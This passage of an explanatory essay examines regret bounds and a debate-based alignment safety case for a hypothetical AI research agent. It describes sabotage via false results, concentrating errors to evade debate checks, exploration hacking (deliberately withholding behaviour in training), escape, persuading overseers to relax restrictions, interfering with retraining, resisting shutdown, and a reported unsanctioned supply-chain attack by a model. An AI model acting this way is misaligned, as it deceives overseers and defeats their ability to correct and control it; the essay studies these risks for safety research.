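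He addresses this by using a richer comparator class, which includes simple modifications of the predictor itself. One is a person who consults the predictor but relies on their own judgement for important decisions. If that person answers 90% of the important questions correctly, the predictor's regret against the person and predictor combined is 900 per million predictions. This regret grows linearly, so a sublinear bound rules it out in the long run.

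But for a single run of a million predictions, the richer comparator may not be enough. The predictor no longer gets credit for trivial successes, but a bound of √T still allows a regret of 1,000, enough for it to fail on every important question. Christiano himself calls the approach "unsatisfying". If the 1,000 decisions could also do serious harm, ρ would be large and the low-stakes argument wouldn't apply.

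### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, build one around the low-stakes bound. Their case concerns a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside an AI company and is somewhat better at it than people. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results that nobody can recognise as false.

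Since people can't judge such work directly, the company trains the agent through debate. In the version the sketch assumes, a prover supports an answer with several smaller claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability. The debate then repeats this process on one of the claims, and continues until it reaches a question simple enough for a person, or a model that imitates human judges, to settle. The debaters receive rewards according to the result, and the rules should make honesty, meaning giving correct answers, the best strategy for both.

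After training, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive a research paper and reset the datacentre. To show that this setup is safe, they have to defend four claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
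3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Debate supplies the objective that Christiano assumes. His argument about retraining supports claim 3. During deployment, every answer and action goes to a debate, and the company retrains the agent every k steps with the same reward as before, so an agent that behaved well only until deployment would still be under pressure to be honest.

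Because debate leaves some errors, the regret bound has an extra term. Buhl and colleagues give it as order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Suppose k = 10, ε′ is 1%, and one decision can lose at most one unit of value. After 1 million decisions, both terms are 10,000. After 100 million decisions, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 1 million. Because the second term grows linearly, the total is not sublinear, and the average loss can stay near ε′ however long the agent trains. Faster retraining reduces only the first term.

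### Counting the errors that sabotage needs

For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions, Z, the agent would need to take to produce a convincing false paper.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent takes one bad action per project on average. If its bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one project is about 1 in 10 million, and the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 projects is about 1 in 10,000.

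An agent that chooses when to err could concentrate its errors in some projects. Over a million actions across 1,000 projects, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough for ten in each of 100 projects. Retraining won't prevent this if the debates fail to detect the errors. The limit on errors must therefore hold within every project, not just on average across projects. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating its errors across projects, but copies of the same model might make matching choices without communicating.

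The company also checks the final paper in several debates and uses it only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But it passes all five every time if it exploits a mistake that human judges always make.

### Whether debate training produces honesty

When Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, claim 2 depended on a debate protocol that had not yet appeared. In older protocols, a dishonest debater could make an argument whose flaw neither side could find with a feasible amount of computation. A debater who failed to point out a flaw lost, so such an obfuscated argument could defeat an honest opponent or at least force a draw.

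*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) introduces a new protocol that allows an honest debater to win with about as much computation as its opponent. The theorem assumes stability, which roughly means that the answer must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. According to the summary post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the protocol needs this assumption to be useful but not to be safe. On questions where stability fails, the protocol should return no answer instead of a false one. If it returns no answer to most research questions, the agent will be of little use.

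Claim 1 requires that training find the best strategies, which a theorem about those strategies doesn't show. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. The models did not learn the honest equilibrium. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled on strategies that conveyed no information. Larger models or better training methods might do better, but the experiment counts against assuming that good incentives are enough.

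Human judges are another weak point because their consistent mistakes won't average out in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing their judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though judges who are reliable there may be less reliable elsewhere. Some truths may also be hard to defend in a debate. An experienced researcher may know from many past cases that a project will fail, but be unable to break this knowledge into claims that a judge can check.

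### When a model holds back in training

Claim 1 could also fail because the model deliberately underperforms. Training reinforces only what a model does. If a debater never mentions the flaws it notices in its opponent's arguments, it never receives a reward for mentioning them, so training can't make it mention them more often. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking.

The regret proofs require the learner to explore, so they don't apply to a model that avoids some behaviour during training. In debate training, the model's own behaviour determines what data it learns from. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem if the reference model already avoids the same behaviour.

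Suppose pointing out the flaw would raise the average reward from 0.6 to 0.8, but the model does so only once in a billion debates. In a million debates, the chance that it ever points out the flaw is about 1 in 1,000. The model's regret against an honest debater is about 200,000, yet developers see only a steady reward of 0.6, as they would at a true equilibrium with that reward. The error limit ε′ holds only at equilibrium, so it does not apply to this model.

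The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain one and call this a major gap. One idea is to take many samples from a trusted model and use the best one to estimate the attainable reward. Another is to keep training one debater against a frozen copy of the other. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will also need new ways to examine a model's internal workings.

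With this approach, developers only have to show that no available strategy earns much more reward, so they don't need to define or detect bad intentions. Critics reply that a complete guarantee would be almost as hard to obtain as alignment itself. For example, a model might know a password that people could easily check but that no feasible search would find. To rule out the model withholding it, developers would need to ensure that the model volunteers anything it knows that people can verify. A partial guarantee may be enough for the moderately capable system in the sketch, but nobody has yet shown how much exploration that would require.

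### Whether the setting is really low-stakes

Buhl and colleagues think their research setting is plausibly low-stakes. The agent can affect the outside world only by escaping or through what the developers take out of the datacentre, which could include malicious code as well as papers. Regular resets also limit how much it can plan. In an online discussion of the sketch, Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, agreed that this was the weakest part of the argument. A persuasive system might convince people to relax the restrictions, or the agent might interfere with its own retraining.

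Recent incidents illustrate these concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed breaches in 2026, and that October UK AISI published an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). A datacentre with no outside connection should be harder to escape from. But if an escape is possible, ρ has to include the damage it could do, and the bound may become useless.

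Developers can also look for sabotage directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Such tests don't require a theorem about training, but a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists other reasons why a model with a low training loss may still act unsafely, including changed inputs, hostile prompts and a wrong reward signal.

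Researchers in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for industries such as nuclear power, object more broadly to how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that many AI safety cases address only whether developers can find a problem at the time of deployment. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe to use rests on decisions made throughout its design as well as on a final test. The debate sketch partly meets this objection because it relies on how developers train the agent and continues that training during use. But it includes little about decisions made before debate training, such as whether to build the system at all.

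In a high-stakes setting, claims 3 and 4 both fail, because even a single error may be unacceptable and retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would work. Even in low-stakes settings, they don't think current techniques can support a strong argument.

### Regret as a definition of alignment

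In the debate sketch, a regret bound is one step in a larger argument. Kosoy uses such bounds more ambitiously in one proposal, where an AI is aligned with its user if it provably has low regret, measured by the preferences and beliefs the user has at each moment. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) places this kind of work in a wider programme to base alignment on the mathematics of learning.

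A regret bound is attractive as a definition because it covers both competence and intentions. An AI loses value by the user's standards if it misunderstands the user, pursues a different goal or causes serious damage while learning, and all such losses count as regret. Researchers can also state the bound first and then look for an algorithm that satisfies it.

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes expects that researchers would have to rule out strange failures directly before they had any chance of proving a regret bound. Exploration hacking supports his point, since nobody can prove low regret for a model that may be holding back without first showing that it isn't. This is an objection to using regret bounds to find safe algorithms, but they could still be the right test of success.

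Kosoy has raised a different problem with the definition. Like the earlier proofs, the bound assumes realizability, which means that the truth lies within the learner's model class. Suppose an assistant can represent users who want speed and users who want accuracy, but not users who also want to keep their old files. If its user is of this last kind, the theorem doesn't apply, but the assistant may still be able to delete the files. Such a system can do great damage without being able to understand why it shouldn't. A more capable learner might be safe in the same situation.

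To deal with this, Kosoy proposes a second requirement that doesn't depend on an accurate model of the user. It compares the AI with a fairly safe baseline policy, such as doing nothing unusual. Choose an event S, for example the arrival of a better AI, and suppose that from then on someone acts in the best way by the user's standards. The dangerousness of the AI is

expected value with the baseline until S − expected value with the AI until S.

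Both values include what happens after S. Suppose the baseline earns 50 before S and leaves the user able to earn 100 afterwards. The AI earns 60 before S but deletes records the user will need, leaving the user able to earn only 20 afterwards. Its dangerousness is 150 − 80 = 70, even though it earned more than the baseline before S. Dangerousness must be low for every choice of S.

The requirement also limits how an AI may respond when its user tries to shut it down. If the baseline is to comply and the user's stated beliefs support the shutdown, doing something irreversible to the user would be highly dangerous by this measure. Resisting for a long time would also be highly dangerous, because the user would lose value throughout. At most, the AI could resist harmlessly for a short time and then comply.

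Kosoy thinks that low dangerousness may be achievable because an AI can test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. These tests give evidence about the user's beliefs without a complete model of them, and the AI can follow the baseline wherever the evidence is too weak. But people may change their answers after hearing a counterargument, and no number of tests can prove that a convincing counterargument doesn't exist. Kosoy concedes that low dangerousness may be impossible to achieve if the AI needs debate to learn what its user wants.

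Another line of Kosoy's work weakens the realizability assumption. In infra-Bayesian learning, a model gives a set of possible probabilities for each decision instead of a single probability, and the learner prepares for the worst case in the set. For example, if a user will approve one action with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and another with a probability of exactly 0.7, the learner chooses the second. The true probability only has to lie within the set. Kosoy's master's thesis analyses regret for a version of linear bandits with such models. However, it measures regret against a weaker comparator, the best reward that the learner can guarantee. If the user would have approved the first action with probability 0.9, the learner loses 0.2 per round, and none of that loss counts as regret.
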